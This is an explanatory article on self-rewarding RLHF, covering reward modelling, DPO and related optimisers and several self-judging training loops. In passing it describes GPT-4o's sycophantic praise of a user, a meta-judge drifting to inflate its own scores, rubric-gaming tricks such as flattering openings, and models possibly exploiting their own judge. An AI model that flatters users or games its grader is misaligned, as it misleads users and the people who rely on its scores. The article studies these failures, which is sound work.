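# Self-reward in RLHF: when a language model is its own reward model, and how to tell a bad reward from bad optimisation

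## What do the policy, the reward model and the optimiser each do?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. Many qualities people want in an answer, such as tact and clarity, are hard to write down as rules but fairly easy to recognise in a comparison. In standard RLHF, these judgements are first used to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number. The language model then trains on those numbers. In self-reward, the language model supplies the numbers as well as the answers. This removes the need for a separate scorer, but the scorer now changes along with the model it scores, which can make it harder to work out why a training run went badly.

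The policy is the language model being trained. Given a prompt $x$, it assigns each possible answer $y$ a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$. The reward model gives the prompt and answer a score $r(x,y)$. The optimiser is whatever procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) describes the usual pipeline in three stages. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on good example answers. That model then writes pairs of answers, people pick the better answer in each pair, and developers train the reward model on those choices. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to score well on the reward model. For InstructGPT, whose method OpenAI reused for ChatGPT, the first stage used roughly 10,000 examples, the second 33,000 prompts and the third 31,000, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert,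 2025). Leading models now go through many more rounds of training, but the parts are the same.

### From choices to scores

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives a preference pair from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. Asked who the South African president is, Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer. The data include the choice but not the reason for it, so the pair fits a reward for correctness, caution or length equally well.

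To turn choices into scores, most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score and that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ is the other one. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives about 0.73 and a gap of 2 about 0.88. Training minimises the loss $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, averaged over the pairs. The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when the preferred answer scores 2 higher, and 2.13 when it scores 2 lower, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses.

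The formula uses only the differences between scores, so the data cannot determine their absolute level. Adding 5 to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves the predicted choices unchanged. Rafailov and colleagues prove that the best policy also stays the same, even if the added amount differs from prompt to prompt. A raw score of 3 is therefore meaningful only when compared with the score of another answer to the same prompt.

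*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) describes two ways error can enter reward modelling. The first is converting comparisons into single scores, which fits badly when annotators disagree or preferences are circular. The second is generalisation, because the reward model trains on a finite set of answers but must score whatever the policy produces, including answers quite unlike any in that set.

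### The objective and its exact solution

Standard RLHF looks for the policy that maximises expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, usually a frozen copy of the model from the first stage:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The KL divergence is the average of $\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ over answers that the current policy writes. It is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows large when the current policy puts a lot of probability on answers that were rare under the reference policy. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly this divergence is penalised. Rafailov and colleagues say the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and preserves variety. Without it, the theoretically optimal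 policy gives all its probability to the single top-scoring answer.

For any reward and any $\beta$ above zero, this problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The optimal policy $\pi^*$ multiplies each answer's reference probability by $\exp(\text{reward}/\beta)$, then divides by the total $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities again sum to one. This is the optimum because the objective for each prompt can be written as $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \| \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second reaches its maximum, zero, only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

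Suppose a prompt has just three possible answers and $\beta$ is 1.

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Probability × exp(reward) | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 1.48 | 0.53 |

Answer C goes from least likely to most likely, yet A keeps almost a fifth of the probability. Expected reward rises from 0.70 to 1.35 and the KL divergence is 0.32, so the objective is 1.03, compared with 0.70 for the reference policy. A policy that always gives answer C gets the full reward of 2, but its KL divergence of 1.61 reduces the objective to 0.39, which is worse than not training at all. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.5 raises C's probability at the optimum to 0.80.

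### How optimisers approach it

We can do this sum by hand for three answers, but for real text $Z(x)$ is a sum over every string the model could write. Practical methods therefore have to approach the optimum another way.

Policy-gradient methods sample answers from the current policy, score them, and adjust the weights to make better-than-average answers more likely and worse-than-average ones less likely. The advantage measures how much better or worse than average an answer is. In proximal policy optimisation (PPO), another network, the value function, estimates the expected reward from each point in the answer, and the advantage is how far the actual result falls above or below that estimate. PPO also limits each round of updates. A token stops contributing to the update once the ratio of its new probability to its old one moves outside a set band around 1 in the direction the advantage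 favours. The KL penalty is usually subtracted from the reward.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does not use a value function. It samples a group of answers to one prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Rewards of 0, 1, 1 and 2 become advantages of about −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. If all the answers get the same reward, every advantage is zero, and the reward contributes nothing to the policy update for that prompt. The original form of GRPO puts the KL penalty directly in the loss, though Lambert notes that many developers now drop the penalty when training reasoning models.

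Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips both the separate reward model and the sampling. It replaces the reward in the Bradley-Terry loss with $\beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$, which comes from solving the closed-form optimum for the reward. Training then amounts to classifying a fixed set of preference pairs, and the pairs that the policy currently orders wrongly produce the largest updates. In theory DPO has the same optimum as the reinforcement-learning route. In practice the loss rewards only a wider gap between the two answers, and Lambert describes runs in which the probability of both answers falls, the rejected one faster. The lost probability may go to answers that nobody compared. Raheja and Pochhi add that DPO's KL constraint holds only at the exact solution, so it does not restrain the policy during training.

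Best-of-n involves no training. It samples $n$ answers from a fixed policy and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. Instead of $\beta$, $n$ controls how strongly the selection favours high-reward answers. In the three-answer example, best-of-3 returns C if at least one of the three samples is C, with probability $1 - 0.8^3$, or 0.49. It returns A only if all three samples are A, with probability 0.125. The objective is 1.00, very close to the optimum of 1.03 in this small example. However, the system has to generate $n$ samples for every answer for as long as it is in use.

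### Two ways to end up with a bad model

All these methods try to increase the proxy reward, which is the number the reward model returns. The true reward is the quality that people want. Researchers measure it with human ratings, with an exact checker where one exists (as for arithmetic), or with a stronger stand-in model called an oracle. If the proxy reward keeps rising during a run while the true reward falls, this is called overoptimisation.

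An optimisation failure occurs when training misses answers that its own reward would score higher. PPO's limit on updates can cause one. Suppose a problem's solution depends on a reasoning step that begins with a token of probability 0.01, and the limit is 20 per cent. Within one round, the token stops contributing to the update soon after its probability passes 0.012, whereas a token at 0.5 can climb to 0.6. Lambert warns that rare but important steps can lose their training signal this way, so the model never learns to produce them reliably. The reward model may score the full solution correctly, but the policy seldom writes it.

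A reward is defective when it scores worse answers at least as high as better ones. In April 2025 an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o extremely sycophantic. When a user wrote that they felt like both a god and a prophet, the model replied with admiration. Lambert attributes this kind of behaviour to preference data that give too much weight to being supportive and too little to being accurate. If that is what happened to GPT-4o, the optimiser worked correctly, and a better one would have made the model more sycophantic.

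Someone who has only the finished model often cannot tell whether the reward was defective or the optimisation failed. Suppose the three answers from the earlier example have true rewards of 0, 1 and 2. In one run, the reward model gives exactly those scores, but the learning rate is so small that the policy never moves from its starting probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. In another run, the optimiser works perfectly, but the reward model gives all three answers the same score. The factor $\exp(r/\beta)$ is then the same for each answer and cancels, so the optimum is the reference policy, which is again 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The first run is an optimisation failure and the second is a reward defect, but no test of the finished model can distinguish them because both runs produce the same model.

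A badly chosen $\beta$ gives nearly the same result even when the reward model and the optimiser both work correctly. At $\beta = 10$, correct scores and perfect optimisation yield probabilities of 0.46, 0.31 and 0.23, and the average true reward rises only from 0.70 to 0.76.

When a model gets worse, the cause is not much easier to identify. If the reward model scores the three answers in reverse order, exact optimisation at $\beta = 1$ lowers the average true reward to 0.26, but an unstable training run can do just as much damage. One useful sign of broken training code, according to Lambert, is a drop of 10 to 20 points on tests that fine-tuning rarely shifts, such as the general-knowledge test MMLU. Repeated text and sudden switches of language are harder to attribute, because they look like the result of broken code but Lambert lists them among the symptoms of optimising a learned reward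 too far.

The reward model's score for answer C distinguishes the two identical models above. In the stalled run, C scores 2, well above the policy's average of 0.70, so a better answer by the reward model's standard was available. In the other run, C scores no higher than any other answer. Checking this requires the scorer used during training. A separate reward model is a file on disk, but under self-reward the scorer is the policy itself, which changes during training. Unless someone saved a copy, the version that gave the scores at step 100 no longer exists at step 1,000.

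## How does a model grade its own answers and train on the grades?

The best-known form of self-reward comes from *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024). One language model writes several answers to each prompt, scores them against a written rubric, and is trained on pairs of its highest- and lowest-scoring answers. The newly trained model then writes and scores the answers in the next round, so the scorer changes once per round, and each version is saved. Most later work on self-reward modifies this loop.

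### Why let the reward model change?

Developers usually train a reward model on human comparisons and then freeze it. Yuan and colleagues thought those comparisons would then limit how good the policy can get, because the reward model doesn't improve while the policy trains. They also expected answering and scoring to improve each other when one model does both. Scoring an answer against a rubric is itself an instruction to follow, so a model that gets better at following instructions may also get better at scoring.

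A second objection to freezing the reward system is that it may be reliable for the initial policy but become unreliable once the policy has adapted to it. *EvoRS* (2026) revises the reward system during training for this reason. A changing judge could help with both problems, but only if it improves, and the basic loop doesn't guarantee that.

Researchers were already replacing human judgements with a model's. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022, a language model criticises and revises answers according to written principles, and its judgements train a reward model that is separate from the policy and stays fixed. Yuan and colleagues also cite a 2023 comparison by Harrison Lee and colleagues, who found that AI feedback worked about as well as human feedback. Lee's team also tried having a language model score answers directly during PPO, but this took a lot of compute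 because the judge had to run throughout training. Yuan's team avoided most of that computation by scoring a batch of answers first and then running DPO on the results. Other researchers had already run DPO in repeated rounds like this with a fixed external reward model, and the new step was to remove that model.

### One round of the loop

Training started with Llama 2 70B, a pretrained model from Meta, and two small sets of seed data. Both sets came from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations in which people ranked the answers. The model learned to answer from 3,200 top-ranked answers and to judge answers from another 1,630 examples.

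Open Assistant contains rankings but no written evaluations, so the team generated evaluations with a model trained on the first set alone. The model wrote a justification and a score for each answer, and the team kept the evaluations whose scores put the answers in the same order as the human rankings. They also discarded some of the evaluations with a score of 4, which the model gave very often. Training on both sets produced the first self-rewarding model, M1. People therefore shaped the judge at the start, but no person labelled any of the later pairs.

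Each round then has five steps:

1. A fixed chat model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, writes new prompts, with eight existing prompts as examples. Filters remove near-copies.
2. The current model writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model scores every answer out of 5. Scores vary from one attempt to the next, so it scores each answer three times and the team averages the results.
4. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers form a preference pair. If their scores are equal, the pair is dropped.
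5. DPO trains the model on these pairs, and the resulting model writes and judges the answers in the next round.

The rubric in step 3 is additive, with a maximum of five points. An answer earns one point for relevance, a second for covering a substantial part of the question, and a third for answering the question's basic elements usefully. It earns a fourth for being clear, well organised and written from an AI assistant's perspective, and a fifth for expert quality with nothing superfluous. The judge writes a short justification before giving the total.

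The wording of the rubric made a large difference. Before any training on judging examples, the model agreed with human rankings on 65.1 per cent of pairs with the additive rubric, but on only 26.6 per cent with a prompt that offered five levels of quality as a multiple-choice question. Random guessing would get 50 per cent, so the multiple-choice prompt probably produced many ties.

DPO uses only the order of the two answers, so it discards information about how sure the judge was. Suppose four answers have average scores of 4.33, 4, 4 and 3. The highest and lowest, 4.33 and 3, form the training pair. If the scores are instead 4.33, 4, 4 and 4, the 4.33 answer is paired with one of the 4s, and this pair carries the same weight in training. Yet a difference of a third of a point can come from a single judgement that happened to be one point higher.

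The loop also relied on outside models. A chat model wrote the prompts, and the team used Claude 2, an Anthropic model, to decide when to stop training in each round. They saved a copy of the model every 200 steps and had Claude 2 compare each copy's answers with the previous copy's on 253 prompts.

### What happened over three rounds

M2 trained on pairs that M1 had labelled, and M3 on pairs that M2 had labelled. The win rates below come from AlpacaEval 2, a test in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's on 805 prompts.

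| Measure | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New preference pairs used in training | 0 | 3,964 | 6,942 |
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Pairs ordered as people ordered them | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Rank correlation with people (Spearman) | 0.279 | 0.331 | 0.349 |
| Average answer length (characters) | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| Accuracy on GSM8K (school mathematics) | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |

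At the time, M3 had a higher win rate than Claude 2 and one version of GPT-4. In direct comparisons judged by GPT-4, M3 beat M2 on 47.7 per cent of prompts and lost on 12.5 per cent. The researchers compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written which, and also found that later models had a bigger advantage over a baseline trained only to answer.

The win rates are hard to interpret because M3's answers were 2.3 times as long as M1's, and model judges tend to prefer longer answers. The win rates in the table are not corrected for length, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that it may explain part of the gain. Mathematics and logical reasoning benefited least, and they concluded that the loop mostly helps a model make better use of what it already knows.

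The judge improved, but mostly before any self-training. The model agreed with people on 65.1 per cent of pairs after training on only the answering examples, and on 78.7 per cent after training on the judging examples as well. Two rounds of self-training added just 3 points. Those rounds contained no new judging examples, so this gain was a by-product of learning to answer. Some measures did not keep rising. Among the answers to which the model gave a perfect 5, the share that people had ranked best rose from 41.5 per cent to 44.3, then fell to 43.2. Errors at the top of the scale matter more than most because the preferred answers come from there.

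The experiment covered one base model and three rounds. The team expected the gains to level off eventually and had not tested whether the model could learn to exploit its own judge.

### Training the judge as well

The loop trains the model to answer, so any improvement in its judging is a side effect. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), by researchers at Meta, Berkeley and New York University, also trains the judging directly. It adds a third role, meta-judge, in which the model compares two of its own judgements of the same answer and picks the more accurate one.

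The team started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a much smaller model than Yuan's, and first trained it on Yuan's judging examples. In each round, the model wrote seven answers to a prompt and eleven judgements of each answer. The team used the average of the eleven scores to choose the usual pairs of answers. To form the new pairs of judgements, they picked the answer whose scores varied the most, because the judge was least certain about it. The meta-judge then compared the judgements of that answer two at a time. Language models often favour whichever item comes first, so every comparison ran in both orders, and a win in the favoured position counted for less. A calculation like the one used for chess ratings turned the wins into a rating for each judgement. DPO then trained the model to prefer the highest-rated judgement to the lowest-rated one.

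The team also changed how it selected answers, to stop the model's answers from getting longer. Suppose the best answer to a prompt scores 5, the worst scores 3, and the control setting is 0.4. Every answer scoring at least 4.2 then counts as good enough, and the shortest of these becomes the preferred answer. Every answer scoring at most 3.8 counts as bad enough, and the longest of these becomes the rejected answer.

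Over four rounds, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, this time statistically corrected for length, rose from 22.9 to 39.4 per cent. Answers stayed at about 2,000 characters. Yuan's loop with the same length control reached 35.5 per cent, so the ordinary loop accounts for most of the gain and the meta-judge for about 4 points. On Arena-Hard, a set of harder prompts, the final scores were 29.1 with the meta-judge and 27.3 without it. Each score has a margin of error of about 2 points, so the difference could be due to chance.

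It is also uncertain whether the judge improved much. On pairs GPT-4 had labelled, excluding ties, the judge agreed with GPT-4 59.5 per cent of the time after four rounds, compared with 53.1 per cent for the ordinary loop. The test had only 170 pairs, so the gap amounts to roughly ten of them. Agreement with human rankings rose at first, but the rise did not last into the later rounds.

Although the meta-judge can correct the judge, this design has no way to correct the meta-judge, which quickly became biased. When two judgements gave different scores, it chose the one with the higher score 63 per cent of the time in the first round and 98 per cent in the second. DPO then trained the judge to give higher scores, and its average rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5. The team measured this on unchanged answers from the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so the rise came from a change in the judge's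 scoring. They trained the judge in the first two rounds and used only pairs of answers in the last two.

Using a separate reward model to choose the pairs of answers gave a lower win rate. After one round, the win rate was 24.6 per cent with Starling-RM-34B, a specialised scorer with 34 billion parameters, and 27.9 per cent with the model's own judgements. The team suspects that Starling's own bias towards long answers caused the difference.

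### Discounting preferences that change between rounds

When neither answer in a pair is really better, the loop still has to put one first, and DPO trains on that choice as if it were certain. *CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by ranking each set of answers twice, with the current model and with the model from the previous round. If the two rankings differ a lot, training should rely on them less.

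CREAM used Llama-2 and Llama-3 models with about 7 billion parameters in its experiments. Models of this size judged answers poorly when given a rubric, so CREAM instead uses an implicit reward, which compares the probabilities that the trained model and the original model assign to an answer.

With five answers to a prompt, there are ten pairs to compare. If the two models put eight of these pairs in the same order and two in opposite orders, the rate of agreement $C$ is 0.8. (The paper derives this from a rank correlation, Kendall's $\tau$, with $C = (\tau + 1)/2$.) Training then minimises

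$$\mathcal{L} = C\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y^+ \succ y^-) + (1-C)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y^- \succ y^+)$$

where $y^+$ is the answer that the current model ranks highest and $y^-$ the one it ranks lowest. The second term trains on the same pair in reverse. When $C$ is 1, this is ordinary DPO, which always rewards a wider gap between the two answers. When $C$ is 0.8, the loss is lowest when the model gives $y^+$ an 80 per cent chance of being better, and pushing the gap any further makes the loss worse. When $C$ is 0.5, the best the model can do is express no preference.

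In practice, CREAM averages $C$ over all the prompts in a round and applies that one number to every pair. When rankings are unstable, this makes training more cautious across the whole round, not just on the pairs where the two models disagreed.

The team ran two rounds of self-training and averaged accuracy over five tests of science, common sense and mathematics. For comparison, they ran the loop with an external reward model, which relied partly on the tests' correct answers.

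| Model | Before self-training | Plain self-reward | CREAM | External reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 49.4% | 40.1% | 50.5% | 59.4% |
| Llama-3 | 80.2% | 80.7% | 83.4% | 82.1% |

Plain self-reward made Llama-2 more than 9 points worse, while the same kind of training with external labels made it 10 points better. DPO could therefore improve this model, so poor labels are the most likely cause of the decline. CREAM prevented the decline but achieved little of the gain that external labels produced. It did better on Llama-3, where it beat the external reward.

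Part of the benefit comes from lower confidence alone. With a fixed, hand-picked $C$, Llama-2 reached 50.0 per cent and Llama-3 reached 81.3. Measuring the agreement between rounds added another 0.6 points on Llama-2 and 2.1 on Llama-3.

Agreement between rounds is also an imperfect guide to accuracy, because a model can easily share a mistake with its immediate predecessor. On Llama-3, CREAM raised the agreement between successive models from 0.73 to 0.92, but the overall accuracy of the rankings was no more than 70 per cent, which Wang and colleagues describe as unsatisfying.

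### Keeping good and bad answers apart

DPO can get little training signal even when the judge ranks every pair correctly. In Yuan's loop, the preferred and rejected answers both come from the current model. As the model improves, its worst answers improve too, and its answers become less varied. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured the gap between the two answers in Llama3.1-8B by having GPT-4o-mini score both. The gap shrank ninefold over four rounds.

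The form of the DPO update explains why this matters. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, the update is proportional to

$$\beta\,\big(1-\sigma(\hat r)\big)\,\big(\nabla \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y_l \mid x)\big)$$

where $\hat r$ is the margin by which the model already favours the preferred answer, relative to the reference policy. The last bracket raises the probability of one answer and lowers the probability of the other. If the two answers are almost the same, these changes nearly cancel. The paper proves, under a smoothness assumption, that the size of the bracket is at most a constant times the distance between the model's internal representations of the two answers.

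Temporal Self-Rewarding widens the gap between preferred and rejected answers by choosing better preferred answers and worse rejected ones. For each prompt, the current model and the original fine-tuned model write seven answers each, and the current model scores all fourteen. The preferred answer is the current model's best, and the rejected answer is the lowest-scoring of the fourteen, which will often come from the original model. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model, which writes seven more answers to each prompt. If the current model scores one of these above its own best, that answer becomes the preferred one. The current model then trains on the resulting pairs.

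Each round of the team's method involves two DPO runs, so they compared two rounds of it with four of Yuan's. On Llama3.1-8B, their method had a win rate of 29.4 per cent on AlpacaEval 2, against 19.7 per cent for Yuan's. After correction for length, the rates were 27.9 and 19.9 per cent. The advantage was much smaller on the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, at 33.7 against 32.9 per cent before the correction and 38.7 against 35.6 per cent after it.

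Most of the benefit came from the old model's bad answers. Four rounds of training with these answers but without the future model gave a win rate of 29.1 per cent, almost the same as the full method with the same number of DPO runs. The future model helped a little more on the length-corrected measure, adding about 2 points.

The paper says the shrinking gap leads training to collapse, but its own results do not support so strong a claim. The ordinary loop's win rate over the four rounds was 11.0, 15.7, 17.1 and 19.7 per cent, so progress slowed but did not stop. The quality of the judge also limited the results. When Wang and colleagues replaced the model's own judgements with those of Auto-J, a separate 13-billion-parameter judge, both methods improved. The 6-billion-parameter version of Auto-J did about as well as self-judging.

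### Self-critique in released models

The Chinese company Moonshot also used self-judging to train Kimi K2, a commercial model with about a trillion parameters released in July 2025. The launch announcement describes a "self-judging mechanism" for tasks such as research reports, where no program can check whether an answer is right.

In K2's version of Yuan's loop, the model first learns to judge from existing preference data. During reinforcement learning it writes several answers to a prompt, then acts as critic and ranks them by comparing two at a time, instead of scoring each out of 5. The critic also keeps learning from tasks with exact answers, such as mathematics and programming problems. Moonshot reasons that this practice will improve the critic's judgement on other tasks and keep it up to date as the policy changes. It gives the critic an outside check that Yuan's judge did not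 have, but only on some kinds of task, and the critic may still be unable to recognise a dull story.

The critic grades answers using several rubrics. The core ones cover clarity and relevance, natural conversation, and an objective tone without flattery. Others ban tricks that could win a high score without improving the answer, such as opening with a compliment to the user or the question, or explaining why the answer is good. Moonshot's staff also write rubrics for particular kinds of request.

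Moonshot warns that these rubrics may make the model sound more certain than it should, because they penalise disclaimers and reward direct, decisive answers. That would be a defect in the reward instructions, and a more accurate critic would only apply it more consistently. K2's published test scores are for the finished model, so they do not show how much the self-critique contributed.

Moonshot expanded the approach in its next major version. *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes using generative reward models, language models that write out an evaluation, for coding and search agents as well as for chat. These models supplement exact checks where such checks exist, and grade qualities such as the level of detail and the look of finished documents. Moonshot uses several alternative rubrics to make it harder for the policy to exploit any single set of preferences. A generative reward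 model can be a different model from the policy. For some visual puzzles, the older Kimi K2 checked K2.5's answers.

DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, appears to have moved in the same direction with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which NVIDIA lists as released on 23 April 2026. According to Kili Technology, which sells training data services, DeepSeek replaced the usual single-number reward models with a generative reward model on tasks that are hard to check, and this reduced the need for human annotation. It is less certain whether V4 graded itself. PulseAugur's *DeepSeek-V4 trains with novel routing and reward methods* states that the model judged its own answers on complex tasks, but this is a machine-written summary of a single source.

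## How can a policy contain a reward function without being asked to judge?

The judges described so far write an evaluation and then a score. The implicit reward, which CREAM used, needs no written judgement. It is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability under the trained policy to its probability under the reference policy, and it is derived with the same algebra as DPO.

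### Solving for the reward

Rafailov and colleagues took the formula for the best policy, $\pi^* = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \exp(r/\beta)/Z$, and used it in reverse. They started from a policy and worked out which reward it would be the best policy for. Taking logarithms of both sides and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The log-ratio term is the implicit reward. The other term, $\beta \log Z(x)$, is out of reach for real text, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when we subtract the reward of one answer from the reward of another answer to the same prompt:

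$$r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}$$

The Bradley-Terry model depends only on this difference in reward, which DPO software usually reports as the reward margin. DPO can therefore train on preference pairs without computing $Z(x)$.

The three-answer example from the background section, where $\beta$ was 1, shows the reverse calculation at work.

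| Answer | Reference probability | Trained probability | Implicit reward | Original reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.179 | −1.03 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.292 | −0.03 | 1 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.529 | 0.97 | 2 |

Each implicit reward is 1.03 below the original, because $\log Z$ is 1.03 for this prompt. The differences are unchanged, so B still scores 1 more than A, and C scores 1 more than B. The sign of an implicit reward shows only whether training raised or lowered an answer's probability. B's is slightly negative even though B is better than A, because C's probability rose so much.

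Rafailov and colleagues prove that writing the reward as a log-ratio does not restrict which preferences a model can learn. Among all the rewards that differ from one another by an amount that depends only on the prompt, exactly one is the log-ratio of some policy to the reference policy. In the example, we get it by subtracting 1.03. With any other constant, the reference probabilities multiplied by $\exp(r)$ would not add up to one, so they would not form a policy.

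A language model's probability for an answer is the product of its probabilities for each token, so the log-ratio is a sum over tokens, and computing it takes only one pass through each of the two models. Each token's term in the sum is its share of the reward. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) uses these shares to reward individual tokens or steps of reasoning. The method needs only a label for whether the whole answer was correct, which costs less than having people mark every step.

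### Every policy has an implicit reward

Every policy $\pi$, good or bad, is the exact optimum for its own implicit reward, $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. If we put this reward into the formula for the best policy, the reference probabilities cancel and we get $\pi$ back. If a reward model scores the three answers in reverse order, with A first and C last, exact optimisation produces a policy whose implicit reward ranks them the same way. The implicit reward is useful only if the policy learned from good preferences.

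The implicit reward is a poor tool for working out why a run went badly, because it depends only on the finished policy and the reference policy. In both the background section's stalled run and the run with a flat reward, the finished policy is identical to the reference policy. Every answer therefore scores zero in both runs, and the implicit reward can't distinguish them. More generally, a policy is always optimal under its own implicit reward, so this reward can never show that the optimiser failed to find something better.

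Nor can we compare implicit rewards across prompts, because the missing term $\beta \log Z(x)$ is different for each one. Suppose that for another prompt the reference policy already gives probability 0.9 to an excellent answer with a reward of 3, and 0.1 to an answer with a reward of 0. Exact optimisation at $\beta = 1$ raises the excellent answer to 0.994, so its implicit reward is only 0.10. Answer C in the table has a lower original reward, 2, but an implicit reward of 0.97, because it started out rare and had much more room to rise. A rule that kept every answer with an implicit reward above 0.5 would keep C and discard the better answer. (Leaving out the reference policy doesn't solve this. It turns the score into plain log-probability, a different self-reward that favours whatever the model was already likely to write.)

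### Labelling new pairs with the implicit reward

Rafailov and colleagues asked at the end of their paper whether a DPO-trained policy could label its own answers and learn from them. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this with a method called DICE, described in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*. They started from Zephyr-7B, which is built on a Mistral model, and a version of Llama-3-8B. Both had already gone through one round of DPO and had trained on UltraFeedback, a large set of preference pairs labelled by GPT-4.

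In each round of DICE, the current model writes 16 answers to a prompt. DICE ranks them by implicit reward minus a length penalty, then pairs the highest-scoring answer, as preferred, with the lowest-scoring, as rejected. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so scores are never compared across prompts. DPO then trains the model on a mixture of these new pairs and pairs from UltraFeedback.

As in Yuan's loop, the scorer changes once per round, but here the reference policy changes too. In the first round, the score compares the DPO-trained model with the model it started from. In the second, it compares the model trained in round one with the original DPO-trained model, so it measures only what round one changed. Checking the labels later requires both models from each round.

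Left alone, the implicit reward strongly favoured long answers. In the first round, preferred answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than rejected ones. Chen and colleagues therefore scored answers with

$$r_{\mathrm{LR}}(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \alpha\,|y|$$

where $|y|$ is the answer's length in characters. They searched for the value of $\alpha$ that best balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected answers. The search needs no training, because changing $\alpha$ only changes which of the 16 answers go into the pair. A value of 0.023 cut the average gap to 21 characters.

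They tested this choice on Zephyr with one round of training, taking half the pairs from UltraFeedback. The win rates are from AlpacaEval 2.

| Length penalty $\alpha$ | Average answer length | Win rate | Win rate corrected for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,600 | 19.1% | 15.9% |
| 0.023 | 1,848 | 17.7% | 19.0% |
| 0.046 | 1,185 | 10.8% | 14.9% |

Without the penalty, the model won slightly more comparisons, but the correction for length removed that advantage. Doubling the penalty made answers much shorter and lowered the win rate both with and without the correction.

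Balanced lengths don't rule out other biases. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, added a length penalty to a separate reward model and trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO. The answers became shorter, but the model also expressed more confidence and became less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Neither side effect appeared in runs without the penalty. DICE applies its penalty when choosing pairs, not during reinforcement learning, so it may not have the same side effects, but a win rate and an average length would be unlikely to reveal them.

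### How well DICE worked

Chen and colleagues compared two rounds of DICE with more DPO on the UltraFeedback pairs, and with a method in which the model acted as a judge and scored its own answers in text, as in Yuan's loop but without training on judging examples. These are length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Method | Zephyr-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 12.7% | 18.2% |
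| More DPO on the original pairs | 5.0% | 21.0% |
| Model judges its answers in text | 14.1% | 21.8% |
| DICE | 20.7% | 27.6% |

The team chose $\beta$ for each method and model based on AlpacaEval 2 results, which probably inflates all the trained models' scores on that test a little. On Arena-Hard, the harder test, DICE raised Llama's score from 22.3 to 39.1, while the text judge raised it to 28.0.

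Part of DICE's gain probably comes from training on fresh answers from the current model, as Chen and colleagues suggest. But the text judge also labelled fresh answers, so the labels seem to matter as well. The team suspects that the judge's whole-number scores from 0 to 5 were too coarse to separate good answers. An implicit reward can take any value, so it seldom produces ties.

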